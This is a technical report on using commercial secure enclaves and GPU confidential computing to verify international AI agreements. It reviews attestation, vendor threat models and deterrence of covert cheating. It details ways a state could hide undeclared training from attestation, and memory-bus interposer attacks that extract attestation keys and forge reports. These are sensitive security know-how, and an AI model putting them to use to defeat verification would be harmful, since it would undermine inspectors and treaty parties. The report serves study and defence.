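# Commercial secure enclaves and treaty verification between rival states

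## What an enclave promises and what a treaty verifier needs

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA design server chips with this feature, and cloud companies rent out machines with these chips so that customers can run private work on someone else's computer. The industry calls this confidential computing. Technical documents usually call the protected area a "trusted execution environment", or TEE, and a "confidential virtual machine" when it holds a complete operating system. In this report, "enclave" covers all of these.

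Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would also use secure enclaves to prove to a foreign government what a data centre has been computing. Much of the appeal is that some leading AI chips already have the feature. But its designers had a cloud customer and a cloud company in mind, whereas a treaty would use it between two rival states, one of which owns the building, the machines and usually the software.

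Even for commercial use, opinions differ on how useful enclaves are. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), an industry paper whose lead editor works at NVIDIA, describes the technology as a "strategic imperative". *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes it as a useful extra layer of defence that cannot stop a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

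### How an enclave works

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented cloud server. It can encrypt the records on disk and as they cross the network, but an ordinary program needs them unencrypted in the server's memory to compute on them, and the cloud company can read them there. An enclave is meant to let the program use the records without exposing them to the company.

The first protection an enclave offers is isolation. A cloud server normally runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine among several customers and can read the memory of each. When the hospital's program runs in an enclave, the processor's circuits block every other program on the machine, including the hypervisor, from accessing its memory. An enclave doesn't stop the cloud company from shutting the program down at any time, because the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor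 time.

Most of a server's memory sits on chips outside the processor, so the processor also encrypts the data it sends there and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that no software can see. An administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the pattern of reads and writes stays visible.

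None of this helps if the cloud company has swapped the hospital's program for one that leaks. The company could do so because the program arrives unencrypted and the company's own software copies it into memory. The processor therefore computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded, called a measurement, which is a short string that comes out different if anyone has changed even one bit. ANSSI warns that the measurement covers only what was in memory at launch, so the initial program has to check any code loaded later before running it.

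The chip then reports all this to the hospital in a process called remote attestation. The processor writes the measurement into a report, along with its model, firmware version and identity number, and signs the report with a key held in its hardware. The chip maker has certified that key, so the hospital can trace the signature back to the vendor root key, the maker's top signing key. The report should also contain a random number the hospital has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It can also carry a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

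Up to this point the hospital has sent nothing confidential. It compares the measurement with the hash of its own copy of the program, checks that the firmware has no known holes, and only then releases the key that decrypts the patient records. The order matters, since an altered program would simply pass the key on. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (a body that also writes internet standards), give almost this case as an example: a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state. (Their "Verifier" is the component that appraises the report. In arms control, and from here on, the verifier is a state or an inspectorate.)

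The hospital still has to rely on the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. An enclave's selling point is that it removes the cloud company's operating system and hypervisor from this base, leaving the chip maker's processor and firmware and the hospital's own program. In many confidential virtual machines, however, the cloud company supplies the firmware that starts the machine, and ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering of this kind let a customer audit the whole chain from first firmware to running program. A hospital that also stores its decryption keys with the same cloud company must again trust that company completely.

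The chip makers explicitly exclude two kinds of attacker from their security claims for enclaves: someone who opens the server and tampers with the hardware, and the manufacturer itself or a state with power over it. ANSSI advises a customer who fears a targeted attack by the cloud company to find a company it trusts or to run its own machines on guarded premises, which a hospital, for example, can do.

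### Accuracy, adherence and completeness

Two rival states might agree that no one may deploy a powerful AI model widely before it has passed tests for its usefulness in building weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls the party that must show its compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover may be a government or a company under its jurisdiction. Under a treaty with mutual obligations, each state would play both parts, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and each would worry that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure.

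The prover first declares which large data centres it has and what they compute. These declarations would contain model weights, data and code, so the plan is to make and check them using technology that hides the contents from the verifier. Gloria Z imagines a prover declaring that a data centre of 10,000 AI chips only runs certain approved models for users. Each entry in the data centre's log states that a given server produced output Y at a given time by running model M on input X, with hashes replacing the confidential parts. The verifier has to establish three things about such a log.

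- **Accuracy.** The computing happened as declared. A false entry might name an approved model when a forbidden one ran, or exaggerate the work done in order to hide spare capacity.
- **Adherence to the rules.** The declared computing is allowed. An entry can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation, and Baker and colleagues give the example of a prover that openly declares a deployment and hopes the verifier will overlook a missing approval.
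- **Completeness.** The prover has left no significant computing out, whether on the declared chips or in a data centre it never mentioned.

An enclave helps most directly with accuracy. With little change, the hospital's check can show that a particular program ran on a particular chip. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited open-source tool for certifying AI work this way already exists.

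Adherence is harder to establish for the verifier than it was for the hospital. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. The hospital knows what its software does because it wrote it. The verifier is checking a rival's software, so it, or someone it trusts, has to read the source code and confirm that this code produces the program with that hash. AI developers may well refuse to show their source code.

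The commercial design does not provide completeness. An attestation report is evidence that one enclave exists and holds certain code, but no number of such reports can show that nothing else was running. The operator of a genuine, fully attested machine can start a second virtual machine beside the first and put any model in it. The isolation that protects each virtual machine from the other also prevents the first from detecting the second. Gloria Z calculates how much computation this could hide. If each of the 10,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second, then 1 per cent of the data centre's capacity is 10^17 operations a second. At that rate the prover reaches 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

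Baker and colleagues sketch a fix that uses secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software issued a signed certificate for every piece of work, and the prover could neither turn this off nor delete the certificates, the record for that chip would be complete. The scheme does not cover chips the verifier doesn't know about. To find those, the verifier needs another method, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards or ordinary intelligence work.

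Treating the three requirements separately matters because a prover that wants to cheat will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point, though not exactly, because a prover could also spread small violations over several points. Even a flawless proof of accuracy therefore adds little if the regime is weak on completeness.

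### How the roles change

In the hospital's case, the enclave keeps a customer's secrets from the operator, a cloud company. A dishonest cloud company wants the records and might forge an attestation report, but only to trick the hospital into releasing its key.

Under a treaty, the prover operates the enclave and is also the party under suspicion. It has no need to break into the enclave to read its own model, but it would gain a great deal by producing a valid signature on a statement that an approved model was running when another one was. For that it needs a signing key. Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can in principle sign any measurement on an ordinary computer without an enclave. How much can be forged with one stolen key depends on how the vendor derives its keys. A weakness that exposes some of a cloud customer's private data can therefore leave a treaty verifier without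 reliable evidence.

Both sides still need secrecy. The prover wants to keep its model weights and its users' data from the verifier, and one safeguard is to have the tests return only a pass or a fail. The verifier may have test questions that it must hide from the prover, who could otherwise prepare a model to answer them. In that case the verifier is in almost the same position as the hospital, with confidential material on a machine that belongs to someone it distrusts.

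A treaty verifier has far less to fall back on than the hospital, which could look for a more trustworthy provider. The verifier has to check this particular operator. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft on attestation, distinguishes confidential computing from embedded devices partly because attackers of embedded devices often have physical possession of the hardware. A treaty puts the cloud server in the same position. Gloria Z describes the commercial adversary as an operator who wants to cut corners, and the treaty adversary as a state that may have had sole access to the machines beforehand, may have leverage over the chip maker, and has intelligence services to call on. The verifier therefore has to plan for both kinds of attacker that the chip makers exclude. For this reason Harack and colleagues, who do see a use for commercial enclaves, assume that both sides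 inspect all the hardware first and monitor it continuously afterwards.

### The covert adversary

Even against an opponent with those resources, security does not have to be perfect, because the prover wants the treaty to stay in force while it cheats and so has to avoid being caught. A state willing to be seen breaking the agreement could just expel the inspectors.

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell made this idea precise in work first published in 2007. They study computation among parties who each hold private data and distrust one another. Earlier work had mostly assumed either "semi-honest" participants, who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or "malicious" ones, who may do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines a type in between, the covert adversary, who will cheat in any way available but only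 if it expects not to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings.

Their guarantee depends on a number ε between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. With ε at one half, a party whose strategy would succeed one time in a hundred gets caught at least one time in two hundred. The guarantee has to be relative because nobody can catch a party more often than it cheats. Cheating may still succeed, but tolerating that makes the protocols much more efficient. In one of them, a party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, the other party checks them by opening all but one randomly chosen copy, and the two use the copy that remains. Three copies, with some related precautions, give an ε of one half,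 and ten give about nine tenths.

Such a party is easier to deter than an open attacker because it has something to lose if it is caught. Suppose a state gains *G* if its cheating stays hidden and loses *L* if it is exposed, and the chance of exposure is *d*. Cheating benefits the state on average only if (1 − *d*) × *G* is larger than *d* × *L*. If *L* is nine times *G*, any *d* above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. For a state that does not mind exposure, *L* is zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless exposure is certain, and the verifier has to block each attack physically. A covert state's risk of exposure also grows the longer it cheats. The hidden training run above lasts 116 days, and if each day carried an independent 5 per cent risk of discovery, the chance of reaching the end unnoticed would be about 0.3 per cent.

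The model serves the verifier better than it serves the prover. A verifier can often still act on a violation it learns of some weeks late, but a prover cannot undo a leak of its model weights, even if the culprit is identified. Aumann and Lindell similarly distinguish a weaker guarantee, under which a detected cheat may keep what it learned, from a stronger one, under which it learns nothing. The prover will want the stronger guarantee for its own secrets.

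The first of two serious replies is that the prover can rehearse. It can buy the same chips, build a copy of the monitored installation, and practise there in private until it has a reliable attack to use in the real data centre. The daily risks in the calculation above are then no longer independent, because an attack that goes unnoticed one day will probably go unnoticed the next. Commercial enclaves are badly exposed to this because anyone can buy them. A report signed with a stolen but genuine key also looks exactly like an honest one, so the reports contribute almost nothing to *d*. Any deterrence has to come from outside the chip, from measures such as seals, cameras, inspections of randomly chosen machines, or a second, unrelated source of evidence. Rehearsal gets harder as these measures accumulate, because the prover must defeat all of them at once and leave behind records that will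 survive later checks, but I would not expect it to become impossible for a state with years to prepare.

The other reply is that a prover caught cheating can blame a malfunction. A hash mismatch may come from a hidden training run, a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software. If the prover can blame a malfunction every time, *L* shrinks towards zero and the treaty no longer deters cheating. But the treaty will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, so that a party caught cheating cannot dismiss the result as an anomaly. They also give little weight to the excuse that a computer crashed, since a participant can save its state to disk before each message and resume. That is reasonable for two computers running a short protocol. In a data centre with thousands of chips, some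 hardware is always failing, so the two sides would have to measure the normal fault rate beforehand and agree on what happens when the verifier sees a higher one.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. They add that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows inspectors to assume the worst when a state refuses. Under such a rule, a prover could still blame a mismatched hash on a broken chip, but it would have to let the verifier examine the chip.

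## NVIDIA's published threat model applied to a declared data centre

A treaty on AI would mostly concern GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic when a large model trains or answers users. NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential computing mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and it improved the mode in the newer Blackwell generation. It also publishes a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks the mode is meant to resist and those it excludes. NVIDIA wrote the threat model for companies that rent computers or let others run their models, and a treaty verifier that relied on ordinary commercial hardware would have the same protections and exclusions.

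### From the processor to the GPU

An enclave on the main processor doesn't protect AI work by itself, because the program has to send the model and its data to the GPU, a separate device. NVIDIA's mode therefore starts with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and extends the protection to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the procedure.

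When a GPU starts, circuits on the chip block any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then agrees on a secret key with the GPU and obtains a signed report of the GPU's identity and firmware. The customer's programs can use the GPU only after this report passes. From then on, the driver and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. Since the GPU cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory, the driver places each piece of encrypted data in a bounce buffer, a shared area that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU collects the data there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. The driver and the GPU also count the messages, so an old message sent again fails to decrypt.

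A distant party now has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a company-run service that compares both with known-good values before anyone releases the key to the model weights. A treaty verifier would probably want to make the comparison itself, since it already depends on NVIDIA for the signing key burned into each GPU at the factory. It also depends on Intel or AMD, because the GPU mode uses the processor's enclave as its trust anchor. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who broke the processor's part said this also broke GPU attestation.

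Outsiders have had difficulty examining NVIDIA's design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct much of it themselves in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which describes the system as proprietary and highly complex.

### More than one GPU

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so a confidential computing mode that protected only one would be of little use for checking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, repeats an earlier paper's claim that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread over several GPUs.

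That was nearly right for some years. Hopper had a confidential mode for eight GPUs, but NVIDIA had removed encryption from NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, to improve performance. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed confidential mode on the Blackwell B200 for a single GPU only, although Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU version with encrypted NVLink that same month.

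The statement is now out of date. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight B200s with the NVLink encryption switched on. They work at a company called Confidential.ai. They compared runs on the same machine with and without confidential mode and found these costs:

| Work | Loss from confidential mode |
|---|---|
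| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% of throughput |
| The same on eight GPUs | about 3% of throughput |
| Serving a small model on one GPU with unmodified software | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic | steps take 11 to 13% longer |

NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300 show serving losses between 1 and 7.5 per cent.

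The range is wide because the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed and only the traffic in and out slows down. The processor hands work to the GPU in many small submissions, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. One widely used serving program makes about 185 submissions per step of text generation. This should add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5, and Asad and Grunseid measured an increase of 2.28. Bundling the submissions removes most of the delay. Training has no similar fix, because the GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink, where encryption reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent.

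The benchmark measures the protection's overhead on a single server and does not test whether the protection works. With confidential mode on, network cards cannot read GPU memory directly, so data bound for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the system encrypts data travelling between the GPUs and the CPUs.

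Ansari's wider point, that nobody can yet attest a full frontier training run as one unit, still largely holds. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 1,250 machines that attest separately, and using the new racks would still leave 139 separate units. The software on each unit would have to check the others' attestation reports before working with them, and the verifier would have to confirm that it did.

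### What the commercial promise leaves out

All such products have an economic goal. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes it as making it no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's owner or operator to attack an enclave while it runs. The group concedes that some attackers, such as nation states and some academic institutions, judge viability differently.

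A cloud company that attacked one hospital's enclave would profit only if the hospital's data were worth more than the cost of the attack plus the business lost if customers found out. A state that wants to hide a training run values the result very differently, and it can spread the cost of developing an attack over every server of the same model that it owns. A covert adversary is also deterred mainly by the risk of exposure, not by the cost. The Consortium's list of what an enclave may provide includes data confidentiality and recovery after a fault, but not evidence of hardware tampering. Even an expensive attack may therefore succeed without leaving anything for an inspector to find.

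NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, an undated page of documentation, applies this approach to AI. It covers an administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, a thief who copies model weights from a disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools to the protected program. More generally, nobody with privileged access to the servers, storage or network should be able to see the weights through normal controls. NVIDIA excludes the following:

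- a malicious workload image, meaning a harmful software package from the model's provider
- faulty or over-curious software inside the enclave, including an application that logs what users send it
- a compromised administrator of the service that checks reports and releases keys
- side channels
- physical attack
- denial of service

The threat model's exclusion of malicious workload images matters most for checking adherence to a treaty's rules. NVIDIA assumes that a model provider, a business with private data, a platform operator and a separate authority that releases the keys have different interests, so each can check the others to some extent. In a declared data centre, the prover writes the software, supplies the model and operates the platform. It could build a forbidden function into the package, and the chip would correctly measure and sign it. The software could also record the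 verifier's secret test questions for the prover. NVIDIA notes that high-assurance deployments may still need source-code review, outside audits or reproducible builds. A treaty would routinely need some version of these, and someone other than the prover would have to control the list of approved measurements.

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from how a computation behaves, such as its timing or power use. In the Consortium's example, a simple cryptographic program goes through the bits of a secret key one by one, performing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1, so anyone who records the chip's power consumption can work out the key. A programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy operation for every 0. The Consortium therefore divides responsibility for preventing such leaks among chip makers, software suppliers and application developers. In a treaty, the application developer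 is likely to be the prover, which has no reason to close a leak that shows it the verifier's test questions.

The documents differ on physical attack. The *Trust & Threat Model* excludes it without qualification. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated physical attacks and list protection against basic ones as a goal. An attacker who inserts an interposer, a small circuit board placed between two components to read or alter the traffic, should learn nothing from the link to the GPU or from main memory. The Consortium's scope is similar. It covers tapping a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port, but excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the chip, such as scraping it open or probing it with an electron microscope.

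NVIDIA's white paper leaves the encryption of main memory, which belongs to the processor, to Intel and AMD, but neither company undertakes to protect it against interposer attacks. After researchers used interposers to break current Intel enclaves, Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD took the same position. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues compare four processor makers' designs and show that Intel's protects against the theft of data from chilled memory chips while AMD's does not, although the Consortium counts this attack as covered. A treaty that required only "confidential computing" would not specify which of these protections the verifier was getting.

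### ANSSI's four attackers

ANSSI sorts attackers by what they can reach. A tenant is another customer on the same machine, who may pick up information through a side channel or break out of its own virtual machine. A malicious administrator controls the host's software, decides which workloads start, and can alter them before they do. A physical attacker can read and write the memory chips and interfere with the connections between components, and the most skilled can extract keys from the processor. The fourth attacker is the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who can copy the private keys in the hardware. ANSSI also includes anyone with enough power to coerce a supplier in this group.

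The chip makers exclude physical attackers and the manufacturer from their threat models. ANSSI objects that sellers still present confidential computing as equal to running a program on one's own premises, which would require it to resist someone who can open the server.

ANSSI thinks ordinary virtual machines should be adequate against a tenant, and recommends confidential ones as an extra precaution. Confidential virtual machines are meant to stop attacks by the administrator, and no other commercial product offers hardware protection against those attacks. But ANSSI judges this protection too weak to withstand a targeted attack.

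The enclave still depends on the host for almost everything around it. An operating system written for ordinary computers assumes that its hardware behaves properly, but in a confidential virtual machine the hostile host supplies the virtual devices and delivers the interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause and deal with an event. Researchers have used unexpected interrupts to change what a protected program does, and have run enclaves one instruction at a time to watch for patterns. ANSSI observes that attackers have regularly got round these protections in the decade since they appeared. It also could not point to an independent certificate. In October 2025, Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, had no profile for remote confidential computing.

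This finding matters more for a treaty than the exclusions do, because it concerns an attack the vendors accept as their responsibility. They will treat a successful attack as a flaw and try to issue a fix. A cloud customer can install the update and carry on, but a verifier must also decide which of the old firmware's reports, covering months, it can still believe.

### The case for the exclusions

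For cloud customers, the vendors have a good case. The Consortium accepts that absolute security doesn't exist and claims only that enclaves can protect data in use significantly better than other techniques. The operator of an ordinary rented machine can read everything on it, so a customer gains a good deal if software attacks stop working. An attacker with a stolen administrator password can reach thousands of machines from another continent, while one using an interposer has to stand at the right server with tools. Cloud companies already keep such people out. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate management networks as part of a secure data centre.

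Removing every side channel would also slow programs more than most customers would accept. Bertani and colleagues describe a software defence against one family of leaks from encrypted memory, and in the worst case it slows a program by a factor of 40. Asad and Grunseid expect most operators to give up confidentiality if it halves their throughput. A customer who does not trust a processor's manufacturer has no safe way to use that processor, with or without an enclave.

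These arguments work because the cloud company has a business to protect and the customer can leave. Neither condition helps a verifier.

| Attacker | Vendors' position | In the cloud | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Covered, except for side channels | A stranger who happens to rent space on the same server | The prover chooses the other tenants and can be one itself |
| Malicious administrator | Covered, but ANSSI doubts the protection | A rogue employee whom the company also wants to catch | Staff acting on the prover's orders, with time to prepare |
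| Physical attacker | Excluded by chip makers; NVIDIA's documents differ on simple attacks | An intruder or technician who must get past the company's controls | The owner of the building, whose own guards control access |
| Manufacturer or its supply chain | Excluded | A company with little reason to risk its name over one customer | A firm that one of the two states may be able to coerce |
| Author of the workload image | Excluded | A model provider under contract | The prover, whose software is the thing under inspection |
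| Operator who cuts off the service | Excluded | A supplier in breach of its contract | The prover, which leaves a gap in the verifier's record |

ANSSI treats its attackers separately, and a cloud customer can reasonably do the same, but a prover can combine the top three. Its administrator can start a chosen virtual machine while its engineer records what crosses the memory bus, so each supplies information the other would lack. The manufacturer may pose a risk to both sides, because a prover that buys foreign chips can fear a hidden function in them while the verifier fears a forged report.

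### A machine that goes silent

No software can stop the operator of a data centre from cutting the power or disconnecting the network. In the edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a cluster, the operator can also delete a workload or refuse to schedule it. A cloud customer loses its service, but its secrets stay protected because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the hardware destroys the encryption keys when the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets.

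If the verifier expects a response from every registered chip, the prover cannot switch one off without the verifier noticing. A chip that does not respond might be broken, idle, or doing undeclared work, so the verifier should treat it as unaccounted for until it responds again or an inspector has examined it. Sealing the chip while it is out of service, or separately measuring its power supply, would settle most cases.

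Using silence this way would require a change to commercial practice. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up, after which the customer's work runs without further checks. A verifier would have to request attestation repeatedly throughout the machine's life. It would also need to collect the log as the machine produces it, because a reset that protects a customer's secrets would also erase any evidence held only in the enclave's memory.

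### One per cent of 10,000 chips

In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. An undeclared 1 per cent of it could reach the same threshold in about 116 days without a single false report.

NVIDIA's mode assigns each whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time. The prover could therefore set aside 100 GPUs, equivalent to twelve and a half eight-GPU servers, and run at least one hidden virtual machine on each server involved. It could also use all 10,000 GPUs for 14.4 minutes a day by ending the approved virtual machines, starting others, and then restoring the approved ones. In either case, every report the verifier receives can be genuine and validly signed, and show an approved program and current firmware.

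The figure of 116 days assumes that the hidden chips each sustain 10^15 useful operations a second around the clock, work together efficiently and never need to restart the run. Real training is slower. Asad and Grunseid measured about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per GPU without confidential mode and 5.5 × 10^14 with it. At those speeds, 100 chips would need 185 and 210 days respectively. The threshold makes a larger difference. Ansari cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Even at 10^15 operations a second each, the hidden chips would take more than three years to reach that threshold. To keep a year's hidden work below 10^24 operations, the verifier has to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of the data centre's chips, which is 32 chips, or four servers.

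The reports from the approved virtual machines cannot reveal the hidden ones, because they contain no count of the other virtual machines on the server or the GPUs assigned to them. Only the hypervisor has a complete list of what is running, but confidential computing deliberately leaves the hypervisor outside the trusted computing base, so it is neither measured nor trusted. The reports also don't establish that the chip is in the declared building, because, according to ANSSI, proof of a genuine enclave shows only that it exists "somewhere".

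A verifier is unlikely to notice that 1 per cent of output is missing. Asad and Grunseid found that single test runs varied by about two percentage points, and one early run appeared to lose 16 per cent when the true figure was 2, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state. The choice of software makes an even larger difference. A prover could tune its serving program to lose 3 per cent, declare the output of an untuned one that loses 35, and keep the difference for undeclared work. Counters on the chip that record how much work it has done would reduce this uncertainty, but NVIDIA turns performance counters off in its full confidential mode because they can leak a customer's secrets, and leaves them available only in a separate mode for developers. A treaty would need to make some of them available in a form that would show the verifier how busy a chip was without revealing what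 it computed.

Repeated attestation would be more effective. The verifier could demand a fresh report from every registered GPU once a day, at a random moment, with a deadline too short for the prover to end a hidden virtual machine and restart the approved one. If the prover uses all the chips for hidden work for 14.4 minutes a day, each demand has a 1 per cent chance of falling in that period. Over 116 days, the chance that at least one demand does so is about 69 per cent. With ten demands a day, the prover's chance of escaping all of them over the same period falls to roughly one in 100,000. The two sides would have to measure how quickly honest machines can answer, which the Blackwell benchmark does not cover, and the method fails if the prover has obtained a signing key.

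If the prover has permanently set aside 100 chips, a single demand will show that they do not answer. The prover can then say that they are under repair, which may be true of some of them in a data centre of this size, so inspectors would have to find and examine them. Unregistered chips receive no demands, and an approved program with a hidden function can answer every demand correctly. To detect either, the verifier needs evidence from outside the enclave, such as records of network traffic and recomputation of randomly chosen work.

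## Attacks on the memory bus: TEE.fail and DDRop

Demanding attestation reports at random moments catches a prover only if the prover cannot sign the reports itself. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had used less than $1,000 of equipment to take signing keys from fully updated Intel servers. In September 2026, a second group produced a false report without stealing a key. Both groups attacked the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. Server enclaves encrypt the data they send over this wiring, but Intel accepted two gaps in the encryption so that enclaves could use far more memory.

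### Two gaps in the encryption

Intel's server processors offer SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and each block's ciphertext depends only on a secret key, the block's address and the data in it.

Suppose an enclave keeps a test result at address 5000 and updates it after each test. Someone recording the bus would see something like this, with the ciphertexts shortened:

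| Test | Value written | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PASS | 8C41 |
| 2 | FAIL | 1F7B |
| 3 | PASS | 8C41 |

The observer doesn't have the key but can see that tests 1 and 3 had the same result. If it knows the result of test 1 from another source, it also knows the result of test 3. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. PASS would produce a different ciphertext at address 6000, so the observer has to start again for each address.

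In a technical paper on its memory protection, Intel (2026) acknowledges that a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each location. A programmer can make this harder by mixing random values into the data. A random value that stays the same only makes the dictionary larger, so the value has to change with every write, which takes extra storage.

The other gap is the lack of freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. An attacker who can change what the memory holds could exploit this after test 2 by putting the old ciphertext 8C41 back at address 5000. The processor would decrypt it correctly as PASS, and nothing would indicate that the enclave had since written FAIL.

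### Why servers lost the counters

The processor can close both gaps by counting the writes to each location and mixing the current count into the encryption. PASS then produces a new ciphertext each time it is written, and an old ciphertext no longer decrypts properly because the count has changed.

The counts are difficult to store. Processors read memory in lines of 64 bytes, and 1 TB of memory contains about 17 billion lines. At 8 bytes each, the counts would fill 128 GB, far more than a processor can hold. Storing them in the memory modules would let an attacker restore an old count along with the old data.

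A hash tree solves this problem. The processor groups the counts in eights and stores a check code for each group. It computes the code from the eight counts, a secret key and one further count, which rises whenever any of the eight changes. It does the same with these further counts, level by level, until the few that remain fit inside the processor. With 512 lines, for example, there are 64 counts on the next level, then 8, then 1. An attacker who restores old data must also restore every count above it, but cannot reach the last one because it is inside the processor.

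Intel's original SGX, made for PCs, used a tree of this kind. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain why Intel dropped the tree for servers. Programs that used a lot of protected memory ran slower because the processor had to fetch several levels of the tree as well as the data. The tree also took up memory. If each 64-byte line needs an 8-byte count and an 8-byte check code, for example, the overhead is a quarter of the protected memory, before counting the upper levels.

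Cloud computing made both problems worse because customers wanted to put whole applications in an enclave. According to the conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel aimed to raise the supported memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of about 2,000. Each added level of the tree multiplies its capacity by eight, so this would have taken four more levels unless Intel also stored more counts on the chip.

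Without the tree, the only remaining overhead was a small delay for encryption. Intel added other protections against hostile software, including a check at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory. Johnson and colleagues listed integrity and replay protection as lost against someone tampering with the hardware. They claimed confidentiality only against an adversary who sees the ciphertext once. Intel published all this in March 2021, more than four years before TEE.fail.

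The PC version is no longer an alternative because Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending enclaves against physical attack. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic at present.

### TEE.fail

Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail used these gaps on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory. WireTap recorded the bus to build a dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker could restore old ciphertext. It could read and write the memory of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM.

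TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small security company, built a passive interposer, which records traffic without changing it. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang's team used second-hand instruments to bring it below $1,000, but had to slow the memory bus so that the old equipment could keep up. The recorder could follow only one of the server's many memory channels, which was enough because an attacker who controls the operating system can direct the target data to that channel.

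The researchers mainly targeted a small Intel-signed enclave that certifies a server's attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on it. The values this enclave reads while signing depend on its secret key, and deterministic encryption let the researchers recognise those values on the bus. They recovered the key from a single signing operation and could then sign a report for any program on any computer. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a remote customer would have found nothing wrong with it.

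The researchers then passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation check while running AI software without any enclave. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and did not need to steal NVIDIA's signing keys. A GPU's report covers its identity and firmware, so a remote party relies on the processor's report to learn which program controls the GPU. The researchers could now forge the processor's report.

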